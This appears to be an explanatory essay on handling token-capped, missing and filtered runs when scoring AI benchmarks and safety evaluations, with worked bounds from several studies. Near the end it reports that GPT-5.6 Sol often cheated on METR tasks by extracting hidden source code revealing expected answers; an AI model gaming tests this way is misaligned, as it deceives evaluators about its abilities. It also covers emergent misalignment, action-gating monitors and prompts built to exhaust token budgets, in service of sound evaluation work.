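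Sampling error also outweighs the uncertainty from missing outcomes in *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), a study of software agents with 1 missing outcome among 1,200. Agents that started work directly solved 133 of 240 tasks, while agents that planned first solved 109 of 239, with one result missing. Depending on that result, the solve rate with planning was 9.6 or 10.0 points lower. The 95% intervals for this difference run from about −20 points to near zero. For Model A, by contrast, capped runs account for 25 of the 35 points in the interval, and extra prompts can remove only the other 10.

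### Orderings that survive every possibility

If the intervals for two systems do not overlap, the missing outcomes cannot change which one did better, even if the intervals are wide. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, compared ways to supervise a simulated bank assistant and found several orderings that the missing outcomes could not change and one that they could.

All three systems in the study first checked that the assistant's proposed action was well formed. The first then carried it out. The second also asked a language model to allow the action, block it or mark it for review. The third gave the same choice to a commercial classifier, which picks a category and gives probabilities. If the model or classifier blocked an action or marked it for review, the assistant could try again, up to three denials.

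Khatchadourian scheduled 1,080 conversations, and 47 of them had no usable outcome because the response was malformed, the connection failed, or the request exceeded a size limit. If the model reached its output limit without producing anything usable, the conversation counted as a failure. The 47 missing outcomes are therefore not capped generations, but the bounds are calculated in the same way. The table gives the lowest and highest possible number of completed tasks.

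| Version of the test | Conversations per system | Basic checks only | Language model gate | Classifier gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 270 | 121–131 | 81–88 | 70–77 |
| Gemini runs the assistant | 30 | 15–16 | 13–14 | 8 |
| Assistant finds documents by keyword search | 60 | 15–28 | 8–11 | 9–14 |

In the main test, the ranges do not overlap. Even if all seven of the classifier's missing conversations had succeeded, it would have completed 77 tasks, fewer than the 81 that the language model gate completed. The same order holds in the Gemini version. With keyword search, the basic checks complete at least one more task than either other system, even though 13 of their 60 outcomes are missing. The other two systems could rank in either order, since the classifier's result minus the language model's lies between −3.3 and +10 percentage points.

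Khatchadourian could not run the planned significance test because it required known outcomes for both gates on all three attempts at each of the 90 tasks in the main test, and 14 missing outcomes affected 13 tasks. On the 77 complete tasks, the classifier's success rate was 3.0 points lower, with a 95% interval from −7.8 to +1.7. The worst-case range over all 270 conversations was −6.7 to −1.5 points.

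The 95% interval includes zero and the worst-case range does not because they account for different kinds of uncertainty. The worst-case range shows that the classifier completed fewer tasks in this test, whatever the missing outcomes were. The 95% interval accounts for sampling error, but only for tasks like those with complete results. An interval that accounted for both would very likely include zero, because the upper end of the worst-case range is only 1.5 points below it. It therefore isn't safe to conclude that the language model gate would do better on new banking tasks.

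A system that completes more tasks isn't necessarily safer, since a gate may reduce the number of completed tasks by stopping actions it should stop. The gates also failed to judge many actions. In the main test, 98.2% of the language model's answers were valid decisions, but it gave valid decisions on only 70.3% of the actions it was supposed to check, because many requests were too long to send.

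Khatchadourian therefore tested the gates separately on 108 constructed situations with known right answers, asking about each one three times. The language model was right 80.6% of the time if its missing decisions are counted as wrong and 83.0% if they are counted as right. The same bounds for the classifier were 54.0% and 54.9%, so the language model did better however the missing decisions are counted.

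A final test did involve a token cap. The gates had to decide whether to allow a customer referral under an offer with an expiry date. In 40 requests to each gate, today's date was missing, so the right decision was to ask for a review. The classifier allowed all 40. The language model allowed 20, asked for a review in 3, and gave no decision in the other 17 because it hit its cap of 4,096 tokens, almost always while still reasoning. Of the 23 decisions it gave, 3 (13%) were right. Over all 40 requests, the share is between 7.5%, if all 17 missing decisions are counted as wrong, and 50%, if all are counted as right. The language model therefore made between 3 and 20 more correct decisions than the classifier.

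## Do capped generations differ from completed ones?

An evaluator who drops capped runs or fills in their scores assumes something about μ0, the average score those runs would eventually get, that can't be checked from ordinary records. Reading the cut-off text, raising the cap, or interrupting the model and asking for an answer provides some evidence, but these methods can give very different estimates. For Qwen3-8B on school arithmetic, grading the cut-off text gives 32%, while results with a larger cap imply about 90%.

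### Loops and slow reasoning

At a very high cap, most of the runs that remain unfinished may be stuck. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) ran three models 30 times on each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, with a cap of 65,536 tokens. Only 31 of the 45,000 responses reached the cap. Llama-3.3-70B, which has no separate reasoning phase, produced 6 of them, and two Nvidia reasoning models, Nemotron Nano 9B and Nemotron Super 49B, produced 9 and 16 respectively. In 25 of the 31, the last 4,096 tokens repeated exactly, with a cycle of at most 2,048 tokens, and four of those runs were repeating a single token. Chen scored all 31 as zero, which is hard to dispute for the 25 loops because a larger cap seems unlikely to produce an answer.

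Repetition doesn't quite prove that a response would have looped forever. Five of Llama's few long responses that ended on their own had also repeated before they stopped. For the two Nemotron models, however, every capped response had a more repetitive tail than any response that ended normally.

The figure of 31 also leaves out a fourth model Chen had planned to include, Llama-3.1-8B, which hit the cap on 2 of 8 trial requests. In the main run it finished 4,354 responses within twelve minutes and then slowed to about 1.2 a minute. Chen stopped it after three hours, with 4,565 of 15,000 done, and removed it from the study. Nobody scored or inspected those responses, so the share of loops is unknown, but Llama was probably the most prone to them of the four models.

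Lower caps mostly catch slow runs. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also has no separate reasoning phase, on all 500 MATH-500 problems at four caps:

| Cap | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| 512 | 45.0% |
| 600 | 36.0% |
| 1,280 | 3.2% |
| 4,096 | 0.4% |

Nearly all the runs that a 600-token cap stops would therefore have ended by 4,096 tokens. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, often reached the cap even at 4,096 tokens. On a sample of 50 MATH-500 problems, it reached the cap in 58% of runs at 600 tokens and 22% at 4,096. Its run lengths fell into two groups, with 22 runs ending in under 750 tokens and 11 continuing past 4,000.

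Cochran concludes that this model either solves a problem quickly or starts deliberating and doesn't finish within any of the caps he tried. Those 11 runs could be loops, but 4,096 tokens is too few to tell. In Chen's study, half of Nemotron Nano's wrong answers took more than 9,924 tokens, and nearly all of those runs ended. The 22% is also imprecise. In a similar 50-problem sample, Qwen's rate at 600 tokens was 30%, compared with 36% on the full set.

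### Grading the text that was cut off

Some evaluators grade capped responses as they stand, which gives a direct comparison with completed ones. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on the 1,319 school arithmetic questions of GSM8K, with a 512-token cap. They classed 37.4% of the responses as finished. Of these, 99.0% were right, compared with 31.8% of the rest.

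That 31.8% is not μ0, because the software graded text that broke off before the end. It looked for a boxed answer, then for two kinds of final-answer marker, and otherwise took the last number in the text. A run that stops halfway through a calculation therefore counts as correct if the last number it wrote matches the answer. The figure is not a clean within-cap outcome either, since a user would not know that the last number was meant as an answer.

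The "truncated" group also includes some responses (about 4% of the total) that ended on their own just short of the 512-token cap, because Nie and colleagues counted a response as finished only if it used less than 95% of the cap. If those were all correct, the responses that hit the cap scored about 27%.

Nie and colleagues report that accuracy falls below 6% without their extraction rules, which they take as evidence that truncated reasoning rarely contains a readable answer. But the finished responses alone should give an accuracy of 37%. The stricter grading must have rejected most of those responses too, so the drop is weak evidence about truncation.

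A better estimate of μ0 comes from their results at a higher cap. At 2,048 tokens, thinking mode caught up with the model's non-thinking mode, which had reached 93.1% at 512 tokens. The researchers used greedy decoding, so a response that finished within 512 tokens should come out the same under the larger cap. If "caught up" means about 93%, then

0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × μ0 = 0.931,

which gives a μ0 of about 90%. The capped responses were mostly on their way to a correct answer. The possible treatments of the 512-token data compare as follows:

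| Treatment of the capped responses | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 37.0% |
| Grade the cut-off text | 56.9% |
| Drop them | 99.0% |
| Report worst-case bounds | 37.0% to 99.6% |
| Let them run to 2,048 tokens | about 93% |

Dropping them comes closest here, even though the cap stopped most of the responses. Grading the cut-off text is off by 36 points.

By the bias identity, the cap rate times the gap between the two groups' average grades is how far the average moves when an evaluator drops the capped responses instead of keeping their grades. Here the product is 0.626 × 67.2, or 42 points, which takes the average from 56.9% to 99.0%. This is not a worst-case bound on the cap's effect, because it takes the grades of unfinished text at face value. If μ0 is really 90%, dropping the capped responses adds about 6 points. If all of them would have failed, it adds 62. The worst-case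 interval is 62.6 points wide, equal to the cap rate, whatever grades the cut-off text received.

Dropping unfinished generations makes the average too high by at most πμ1 or too low by at most π(1 − μ1). Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, build tests from items that a model passes about half the time. They give nine reference models 40 trials on each new item and leave out any trial whose judgment the software can't parse. Suppose ten of a model's 40 trials were missing for any reason, and it passed 15 of the other 30. Its pass rate of 50% could be up to 12.5 points too high or too low, and the worst-case interval would be 25 points wide.

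### Letting the runs continue

Chen's cap was high enough that we can apply a lower one afterwards and see how the runs it would have cut off ended. Nemotron Nano used more than 8,192 tokens on between 670 and 700 of its correct answers, more than 16,384 on about 75, and more than 32,768 on 2.

To get μ0, we also need the number of wrong answers beyond each point. Chen's other figures give a range. Nano had 580 wrong answers, half of them longer than 9,924 tokens, and 1% of its 15,000 responses were longer than 18,096. At least 150 runs therefore went past 16,384 tokens, and with about 75 correct, no more than about half of those runs were right. At most 290 wrong answers were that long, so at least a fifth were right. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

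| Cap imposed afterwards | Nano runs it would have stopped | Share of those that went on to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6% to 9% | 54% to 71% |
| 16,384 | 1% to 2.4% | 20% to 51% |
| 32,768 | Under 1% | At most 18% |

These are eventual outcomes, except that the nine runs still unfinished at 65,536 tokens count as wrong. At each of the three caps, at least 96% of completed runs were right. The capped runs therefore did worse at every cap, by at least 27 percentage points at 8,192 tokens and at least 78 at 32,768.

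With a higher cap, the runs that still hit it are worse, but there are far fewer of them. At 8,192 tokens, dropping the capped runs would have raised Nano's score by roughly 2 to 4 points, and counting them as failures would have lowered it by nearly 5. At 32,768 tokens, dropping them would have raised the score by less than 1 point and counting them as failures would have lowered it by almost nothing, so the choice hardly matters for this model at that cap.

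A cap of 8,192 tokens cuts off different kinds of run from different models. Between 64% and 79% of the Nemotron Super runs that went past that length ended correctly. Llama-3.3-70B gave only one or two correct answers beyond it, and at least six of its runs never ended within 65,536 tokens, so at most a quarter of its long runs were right. Llama's median response is 463 tokens, compared with 1,890 for Nano and 2,249 for Super. A response of 8,192 tokens is unusual for Llama and may well mean that something has gone wrong, whereas the reasoning models can reach that length just because a problem is hard.

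Raising the cap can also leave an evaluator's conclusions almost unchanged. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) had a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 1,023 competition problems 128 times each. They called a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the share of truncated responses from 9.6% to 3.2%. The lists of hard problems at the two caps had an overlap of 0.90, measured as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either. Two evaluations with the same cap had an overlap of 0.88, so raising the cap changed the list no more than repeating the evaluation did.

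This is weaker evidence about μ0 than Chen's, because a problem can gain many correct answers without crossing the 10% threshold. But it suggests that few problems were classed as hard only because of the cap.

### Interrupting the model

To limit run length, an evaluator may stop the reasoning early and ask for an answer. Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of how this affects a score in *MamaReason*. They adapted Gemma 4 31B to diagnose conditions in mothers and children, and tested it on 217 pairs of related case descriptions that differ in details pointing to different diagnoses. A pair earns credit only if both diagnoses are right.

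The model had 3,000 tokens for its first attempt. In 94 of the 434 cases it gave no usable diagnosis, mostly because it was still reasoning close to the cap. The software then closed the reasoning and allowed up to 512 more tokens for an answer in a fixed format. Every continuation produced a diagnosis. Adewuyi and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute, which searched the unfinished reasoning for the last diagnosis the model had stated. For comparison, they ran the model separately with its reasoning turned off.

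| Method | Correct pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop pairs without both diagnoses | 98 of 135 | 72.6% |
| Count missing diagnoses as wrong | 98 of 217 | 45.2% |
| Use the last diagnosis stated in the reasoning | 129 of 217 | 59.4% |
| Interrupt and ask for a diagnosis | 138 of 217 | 63.6% |
| Separate run without reasoning | 116 of 217 | 53.5% |

Whether reasoning appears to help depends on how missing diagnoses are handled. If they count as wrong, reasoning lowers the score by 8.3 points (95% interval 2.3 to 14.3). If the software interrupts the model and prompts it for a diagnosis, reasoning raises the score by 10.1 points. An earlier version of the model, from before its final stage of training, showed the same pattern. It scored 52.1% without reasoning, 43.8% with reasoning before the interruption, and 60.8% after it.

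A naive worst-case interval treats all 82 incomplete pairs as unknown and runs from 98/217 to 180/217, or 45.2% to 82.9%. The 94 missing diagnoses are spread over these 82 pairs, so 12 pairs lack both diagnoses and 70 lack only one. The upper limit is probably too high, because some of the 70 visible diagnoses may be wrong. As with the earlier all-must-pass scores, one wrong diagnosis fails a pair, so each wrong one among the 70 lowers the upper limit by about half a percentage point. If 20 were wrong, for example, the upper limit would be 160/217, or 73.7%.

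The upper limit can't fall below 64.1%. Interrupting the model completed 40 of the 82 pairs correctly, and reading out its last stated diagnosis completed one more, so those 41 pairs can't have contained a wrong diagnosis from the first attempt.

Interrupting the model mostly retrieved an answer it had already reached. In 75 of the 94 unfinished cases, the reasoning explicitly stated a diagnosis, and in 67 of those the continuation gave the same one. In one case where the answer changed, the model correctly switched from juvenile arthritis to osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. In another, it had correctly identified a bleeding disorder alongside a postpartum haemorrhage, but lost the credit because it left the disorder out of its final answer.

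In many of these runs, the model seems to have been repeating the same reasoning. In 35 of the 75 cases with a stated diagnosis, it chose that diagnosis at least twice in its last 500 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15 of the 340 cases where it gave a usable answer by itself. Counting mentions of the diagnosis would not have shown this difference, because the model mentioned its diagnosis repeatedly near the end of almost every run, finished or not.

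Scoring forced answers therefore measures something different from scoring uninterrupted runs. Of the 102 cases without an answer at 2,000 tokens, only 8 had one by 3,000. In a separate set of runs with a higher cap, 204 were still going without an answer at 3,000 tokens, and 17 of those had one by 4,096. Another thousand tokens would probably have left most of the remaining 94 cases unanswered, whereas interrupting the model got a diagnosis in all of them. The 63.6% is the right score for a product that interrupts the model in this way, but it doesn't estimate the uninterrupted score, which could be lower if the model kept repeating its reasoning or higher if it caught a mistake.

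Accuracy on capped generations also depends on how the answer is obtained after the interruption. Nie and colleagues compared several methods on 106 MATH-500 problems where Qwen3-8B was still reasoning at 1,024 tokens. Extracting an answer from the output of an ordinary capped run gave 10.4% correct. Giving the unfinished reasoning to the model's non-thinking mode and asking for an answer gave 35.8%, and further rounds of checking raised this to 42.5%. The non-thinking mode could also do some new work on the problem, so even the 35.8% isn't purely a measure of what the capped reasoning contained.

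The difference between a short continuation and a completed run is sometimes small. Cochran sampled five continuations of up to 150 tokens from the end of the reasoning and scored the majority answer instead of the original run's answer. Raising the reasoning cap from 600 to 1,280 tokens reduced the share of capped runs from 36.0% to 3.2%, but accuracy stayed at 50.5%. On average, the short continuations seem to have done about as well as letting the reasoning finish, although the two sets of runs were separate samples and often gave different answers to the same problem.

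### Does the prompt explain the difference?

Capped runs did worse than completed ones wherever the results from Chen and from Nie and colleagues allow an estimate of eventual scores. The gap ranges from about 9 points for Qwen3-8B on school arithmetic with a cap of 512 tokens to at least 78 for Nemotron Nano on competition problems with a cap of 32,768. The small reruns described earlier also vary, from three correct answers out of five for DeepSeek to no new correct answers from 188 Gemma runs. An evaluator therefore can't safely reuse a value of μ0 from one model, task or cap for another.

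A gap between capped and completed generations doesn't by itself make capping informative. Hard problems lead to both longer runs and more mistakes, and an evaluator can correct for differences in difficulty that the records capture.

Chen's results show that the usual difficulty labels would not be enough to fill in the scores of stopped runs. MATH-500 has five difficulty levels, and Nano's accuracy was 91.5% on the hardest level and higher on the others. If hitting an 8,192-token cap were unrelated to the score within each level, the stopped runs would have been right at least 91.5% of the time, but they were right at most 71% of the time. Filling in their scores by level would therefore overestimate μ0 by at least 20 points. Subject doesn't explain the gap either, since Nano scored at least 85.9% in every subject.

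Capped attempts might be no worse than completed attempts at the same problem. Nano solved 433 of the 500 problems on all 30 attempts, so its 580 wrong answers all came from the other 67, where it was right on 71% of its attempts. If most of the long runs also came from those 67 problems, differences between problems could account for much of the gap at 8,192 tokens. In Chen's comparison of lengths, a randomly chosen wrong answer from Nano is longer than a randomly chosen correct one 89% of the time, but the comparison pools all the problems, so it can't separate differences between problems from differences between attempts at the same problem.

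Cochran's data suggest that the problem largely determines which runs hit the cap. He ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 twice with a cap of 512 tokens, once with a high sampling temperature (which makes the choice of tokens more random) and once with a low one. About 225 problems hit the cap in each run, and 195 hit it in both. If the two runs had been unrelated, about 100 would have hit it in both.

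This makes the problem itself a valuable feature to record, but it also leaves many problems with no completed attempt from which to impute a score. Only about 60 of the 500 problems had one capped run and one completed run. An evaluator could compare the two directly on those problems by letting the capped run finish.

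## What capped generations do to safety results

Scoring capped generations as zero is strict on an ordinary benchmark, because the model gets no credit for answers it didn't deliver, but it can be lenient on a safety test. If a score of 1 means that a response was harmful, giving every capped run a zero counts them all as harmless and produces the lowest harm rate that the records allow.

The cautious score for a capped run is the one that can't make the model look better than it is. It depends on whether a high average is good news:

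| Measure | A high average means the model is | Cautious score for a capped run | Scoring it zero gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on an ordinary benchmark | More capable | 0 | The lowest estimate of ability |
| Harmful-response rate | Less safe | 1 | The lowest estimate of harm |
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | Safer | 0 | The lowest estimate of safety |
| Refusal rate on harmless requests | Less useful | 1 | The lowest estimate of needless refusal |
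| Success at dangerous tasks | More dangerous | 1 | The lowest estimate of danger |

How to score unfinished attempts on a test depends on how the result will be used. A developer who advertises a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark should count them as failures. An evaluator who uses the same benchmark to decide whether the model is dangerous can't safely do this, because some of those attempts might have succeeded with a higher token limit. The usual defence of zero-scoring, that users face the same cap, is also weaker for safety evaluations. A developer can limit how many tokens its own customers use, but anyone who downloads an open model can set a higher limit.

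### Why 3% and 4% can both be far too low

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 200 risky requests. The model finishes 150 responses, 6 of them harmful, and hits the cap on the other 50. Dropping the capped responses gives a harm rate of 6/150, or 4%. Counting them as harmless gives 6/200, or 3%, which is also the lower worst-case bound. The upper bound counts all 50 as harmful, which gives 56/200, or 28%.

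The one-point difference between the two single figures is no evidence that the capped responses were harmless. The difference is always πμ1, the cap rate multiplied by the completed-case mean, so it is small whenever harm is rare among completed responses. Here it is 25% of 4%, or one point. For Model A, which had the same cap rate but a completed-case mean of 80%, it was 20 points. If 20% of the capped responses here would have been harmful, the true rate is 8%, twice the completed-case mean.

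The 28% figure is a worst-case bound, not an estimate. It is correct only if all 50 capped responses would have been harmful, which is rarely plausible when only 4% of the completed ones were.

Software that scores capped runs as zero can also make a model look less safe or safer, depending on whether evaluators measure safety or harm, without their noticing. Of the 200 runs, 50 were capped, and 144 of the 150 that finished were safe. With capped runs scored as zero, an evaluator who measures the share of safe responses reports 72%. One who measures the share of harmful responses reports 3%, which readers will probably take to mean that 97% were safe. The two safety figures differ by 25 points because the capped runs, 25% of the total, count as unsafe in the first and safe in the second.

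### Harmful requests and long responses

Refusals tend to be short, while a response that complies with a harmful request may run to many paragraphs, so a token cap might stop harmful responses more often than safe ones. An audit by Wang and colleagues gives some support for this. They checked how often their nine reference models hit the cap on four kinds of test, and graded the cut-off responses along with the completed ones.

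| What the model had to do | Cap rates across the nine models | Models whose capped responses passed less often than their completed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmful requests | 0.9% to 22.9% | 9 of 9 |
| Answer harmless requests that look suspicious | 0.0% to 0.2% | 7 of 9 |
| Follow instructions with several constraints | 0.2% to 12.7% | 9 of 9 |
| Resist pressure to agree with a false claim | 0.0% to 3.2% | 5 of 8 (one model had no capped responses) |

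For every model, the grader judged capped responses to harmful requests safe less often than completed ones. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo to 44 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also had the highest cap rate. The second and fourth rows are much weaker evidence because few responses hit the cap.

Length may not fully explain Qwen3-30B-A3B's result. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a fault that makes the model add accent marks to its text in an endless loop, which they regard as a model failure rather than a sign that the cap was too low. A larger cap would probably not have let those responses finish, but any harmful text before the loop would still have reached a user.

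Wang and colleagues multiply each cap rate by the corresponding gap and treat the product as the most truncation could have shifted a result. The product is below 4 points in 35 of the 36 model-test combinations, so they conclude that the cap did not bias their difficulty scale. But the product is not a worst-case bound, as the Qwen3-8B results on school arithmetic showed. For gemma-3-27b on harmful requests, the product is about 3 points, while the worst-case interval is 12 points wide. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures are 10 and 22.9 points.

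### What the cut-off text can settle

A capped response to a harmful request may already include harmful content, whereas a capped response to a mathematics problem usually has no answer. Whether the harmful content is enough to score the response depends on how the evaluator defines a harmful response.

If a response counts as harmful when harmful content appears anywhere in it, a capped response that already contains harmful content scores 1, whatever the model would have written next. The score of a capped response that is harmless so far is still unknown, because the missing text might have been harmful. If 10 of the 50 capped responses in the example already contain harmful content, at least 16 of the 200 are harmful, and the bounds narrow from 3–28% to 8–28%. Reading the capped text can therefore raise the lower bound but can't reduce the upper one. In this example it also rules out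 the completed-case mean of 4%, which is below the new lower bound.

If only the final answer counts, the cut-off text doesn't show whether the response would have been safe. The model might have withdrawn a dangerous suggestion at the end, or added one, so the bounds stay at 3% and 28%.

If a refusal rate counts only responses that give no harmful help anywhere, a cut-off response that already contains harmful help scores 0 however it would have continued. A cut-off response that opens by declining the request can't yet be scored 1, because the model might have gone on to comply.

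The evaluator has to choose the rule for scoring cut-off responses before reading them, and the grader's instructions have to match that rule. Wang and colleagues used a grader that treats partial help with a harmful goal as unsafe, even if the response includes warnings elsewhere. A harmful beginning therefore decides the verdict, which it wouldn't do with a grader that gives credit for a warning at the end.

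This lets us narrow the interval for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its capped responses were judged safe 44 percentage points less often than its completed ones. Even if every completed response was judged safe, at most 56% of the capped ones were. If the grader was right, at least 44% of the capped responses therefore already contained something unsafe. These account for at least 10 of the 22.9 points in the worst-case interval, which leaves at most about 13 points uncertain.

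If users will face the same cap, the evaluator may only need to know how often harmful content appears before the cap. In the 200-request example, it appears in exactly 16 responses, or 8%, with no missing data. Scoring the capped responses as zero without reading them would have given 3%, so the evaluator still has to grade the cut-off text.

### Reasoning and answers judged separately

Reasoning models produce reasoning as well as an answer, and both can be judged for safety. The cap may stop a response after plenty of reasoning but before any answer. Inferring the missing answer's safety from the reasoning could be misleading.

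*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning models' responses to safe and unsafe prompts, shows why it is risky to predict whether a final response is safe from the reasoning alone. It labels 46% of the reasoning texts and 45% of the final responses as unsafe, but unsafe reasoning did not always lead to an unsafe response. These averages are compatible with the label changing between reasoning and response in anywhere from 1% to 91% of cases. An evaluator would need to know how often it changes, and in which direction, before using the reasoning label to predict the response label.

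*TRACE* excludes samples with no reasoning or no final response, whatever the cause. Four models answered its 1,993 prompts, and 45% of the 5,000 complete samples that remain have unsafe final responses. If each model answered each prompt once, there were originally 7,972 responses, and 37% were removed. The share of unsafe final responses among all 7,972 could then be anywhere from 28% to 66%. The round total suggests that the researchers may also have trimmed the set for other reasons, in which case fewer responses were incomplete. Excluding a sample because it has no final response also discards any unsafe reasoning the model had already produced.

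Some evaluations combine the two judgments into one score. *SaFeR-VLM* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that reason about images and text, used GPT-4o-mini to rate the safety of the reasoning and the answer separately from −3 to 3. The combined score is the average of the share of reasoning traces rated 3 and the share of answers rated 3.

The example of the 200 risky requests shows how a cap can affect such a score. Suppose 126 of the 150 finished responses have safe reasoning and 144 have safe answers. The cap stopped the other 50 during the reasoning, and 20 of those already contained something unsafe, which we assume rules out the top mark.

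| | Safe among finished responses | Lowest possible share of all 200 | Highest possible share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 84% | 63% | 78% |
| Answers | 96% | 72% | 97% |
| Average of the two | 90% | 67.5% | 87.5% |

The completed-case score of 90% is higher than the highest possible score for the full set, because it leaves out 20 pieces of reasoning that we know to be unsafe.

An evaluator might instead grade all the reasoning as it stands and drop only the missing answers. That gives 78% for reasoning and 96% for answers, or 87% on average. The average is within the bounds, but it treats 30 unfinished pieces of reasoning as safe, and it combines two percentages that cover different sets of requests. It's clearer to publish the two percentages separately, each with its number of missing judgments.

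### Filters that remove incoherent responses

Safety evaluators sometimes remove unreadable responses. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained further on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Another model rated each answer for alignment and coherence on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment.

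Such a filter is reasonable because training can damage a model so badly that it produces gibberish. A grader may give that gibberish a low alignment score even though it contains no harmful advice. But with the filter, the misalignment rate covers only coherent answers, much as the completed-case mean covers only completed ones.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) use a more detailed version in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They compared ways of training a model on examples that combine a useful habit with a harmful one, so that it learns only the useful habit. To test for emergent misalignment, they asked each model 48 questions from the 2025 study 25 times each, for a total of 1,200 responses per model, each capped at 2,048 tokens. Each response then had to pass two filters.

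The first filter removes corrupted text, such as streams of unrelated word fragments or repetition that drowns out the content. A model classifies each response as valid, uncertain or defective, and only valid ones stay. Responses that hit the cap are assessed separately and can stay if their content is interpretable, even if they end abruptly. This is better than dropping every capped response, because it keeps text that a grader can still judge.

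The second filter checks whether the response engages with the request. It labels each response pass, borderline or fail (scored 100, 50 and 0) and keeps only those scoring above 50, so only passes remain. Borderline includes responses that lack an important part of what the user asked for, so a capped response can survive the first filter and be removed by the second because the missing part would have come after the cap. Among the remaining responses, only clearly harmful ones count towards the misalignment rate, and mixed or ambiguous ones count as not misaligned.

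The paper's new training method gave lower misalignment rates than the standard one in all three groups of tests that involved harmful advice. Dymkiewicz and colleagues recalculate the denominator each time they resample, so their 95% intervals account for chance variation in the number of usable responses, but not for what the excluded responses would have shown. To judge how much that matters, readers need to know how many responses each filter removed under each training method, and how many of those had hit the cap.

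The validity filter matters most when training changes how many responses are coherent. For example, when Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained one comparison model for longer on a small set of clean examples, many of its responses failed the filter in some tests.

This can create an apparent improvement. Suppose a model gives 1,200 responses, 800 short and 400 long, and 5% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones are harmful. Further training then makes 300 of the long responses incoherent, regardless of whether they would have been harmful, and changes nothing else.

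| | Coherent short responses | Coherent long responses | Harmful share of coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 800, of which 40 harmful | 400, of which 80 harmful | 120 of 1,200 (10%) |
| After training | 800, of which 40 harmful | 100, of which 20 harmful | 60 of 900 (6.7%) |

The misalignment rate falls by a third, even though coherent responses of each length are exactly as likely to be harmful as before. It falls because short responses, which were already safer, now make up more of the average. Comparing only the prompts that both versions answered coherently would correct for this, but it would also remove most of the long responses, which accounted for most of the harm.

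The evaluator could instead divide by all 1,200 responses. The share that are both coherent and harmful then falls from 10% to 5%. Users would see less harmful text, but the reduction comes from breaking the model. The evaluator could make that clear by publishing either rate alongside the share of coherent responses, which fell from 100% to 75%.

If the cap cut off the 300 lost responses, their eventual scores would be missing. The harm rate after training could then be anywhere from 5% to 30%, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether training had made the model safer or more harmful. There would be no such uncertainty if the responses had finished as gibberish. A filter that labels both kinds of response "incoherent" hides this difference.

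### The same three treatments for runs that cheat

Even without token caps, evaluators sometimes have to choose whether to count a run as a failure, drop it or count it as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported that this choice changed its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

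| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Unlike a capped run, a cheating run has ended, so the evaluator can see what the model did. But the evaluator doesn't know whether the model would have completed the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure measures only whether the model completed the task within the rules, just as scoring a capped run as zero measures only whether the model delivered an answer within the cap.

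METR's standard rule is also the least cautious of the three for measuring dangerous capability, because it gives the shortest horizon. Its 95% interval ends at 40 hours, below both of the other estimates. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to treat the cheating runs.

Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon. This helps explain why that interval extends to 11,400 hours.

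The lowest and highest figures are not exact worst-case bounds either, because a time horizon comes from a curve fitted to results on tasks of many lengths. Changing a failure to a success on a short task can make the curve steeper, which sometimes shortens the horizon, so counting every cheating run the same way doesn't guarantee the lowest or highest possible horizon. Any cheating that METR missed also counts as a success in all three estimates.

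METR says that none of the three figures robustly measures the model's abilities. It instead used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It also treated the cheating as a finding about the model's behaviour, and would have lost that finding if it had dropped those runs.

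### When failing to stop is the harm

A response that reaches the token cap can do harm even if its content is benign. Someone pays for the tokens, and on a shared service long responses take up computing capacity that other users need. Attackers can exploit this to run up an operator's bill or slow the service for everyone.

When the harm being tested is failure to stop within the cap, a capped run scores one, so the average score is the cap rate, π. The same run can score zero in a test of correct answers within the cap, and its score can be unknown in a test of harmful content.

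*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) measured response lengths for nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which now have successors. It used nine sets of prompts designed to produce very long responses and one set of ordinary user requests for comparison. Each model answered 100 prompts from every set four times, for 4,000 responses per model, with a cap of 5,000 tokens. The paper reports the full distribution of lengths and the cap-saturation rate, which is the share of responses that pass 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 tokens. All three shares are fully observed, because they only require counting tokens up to the cap.

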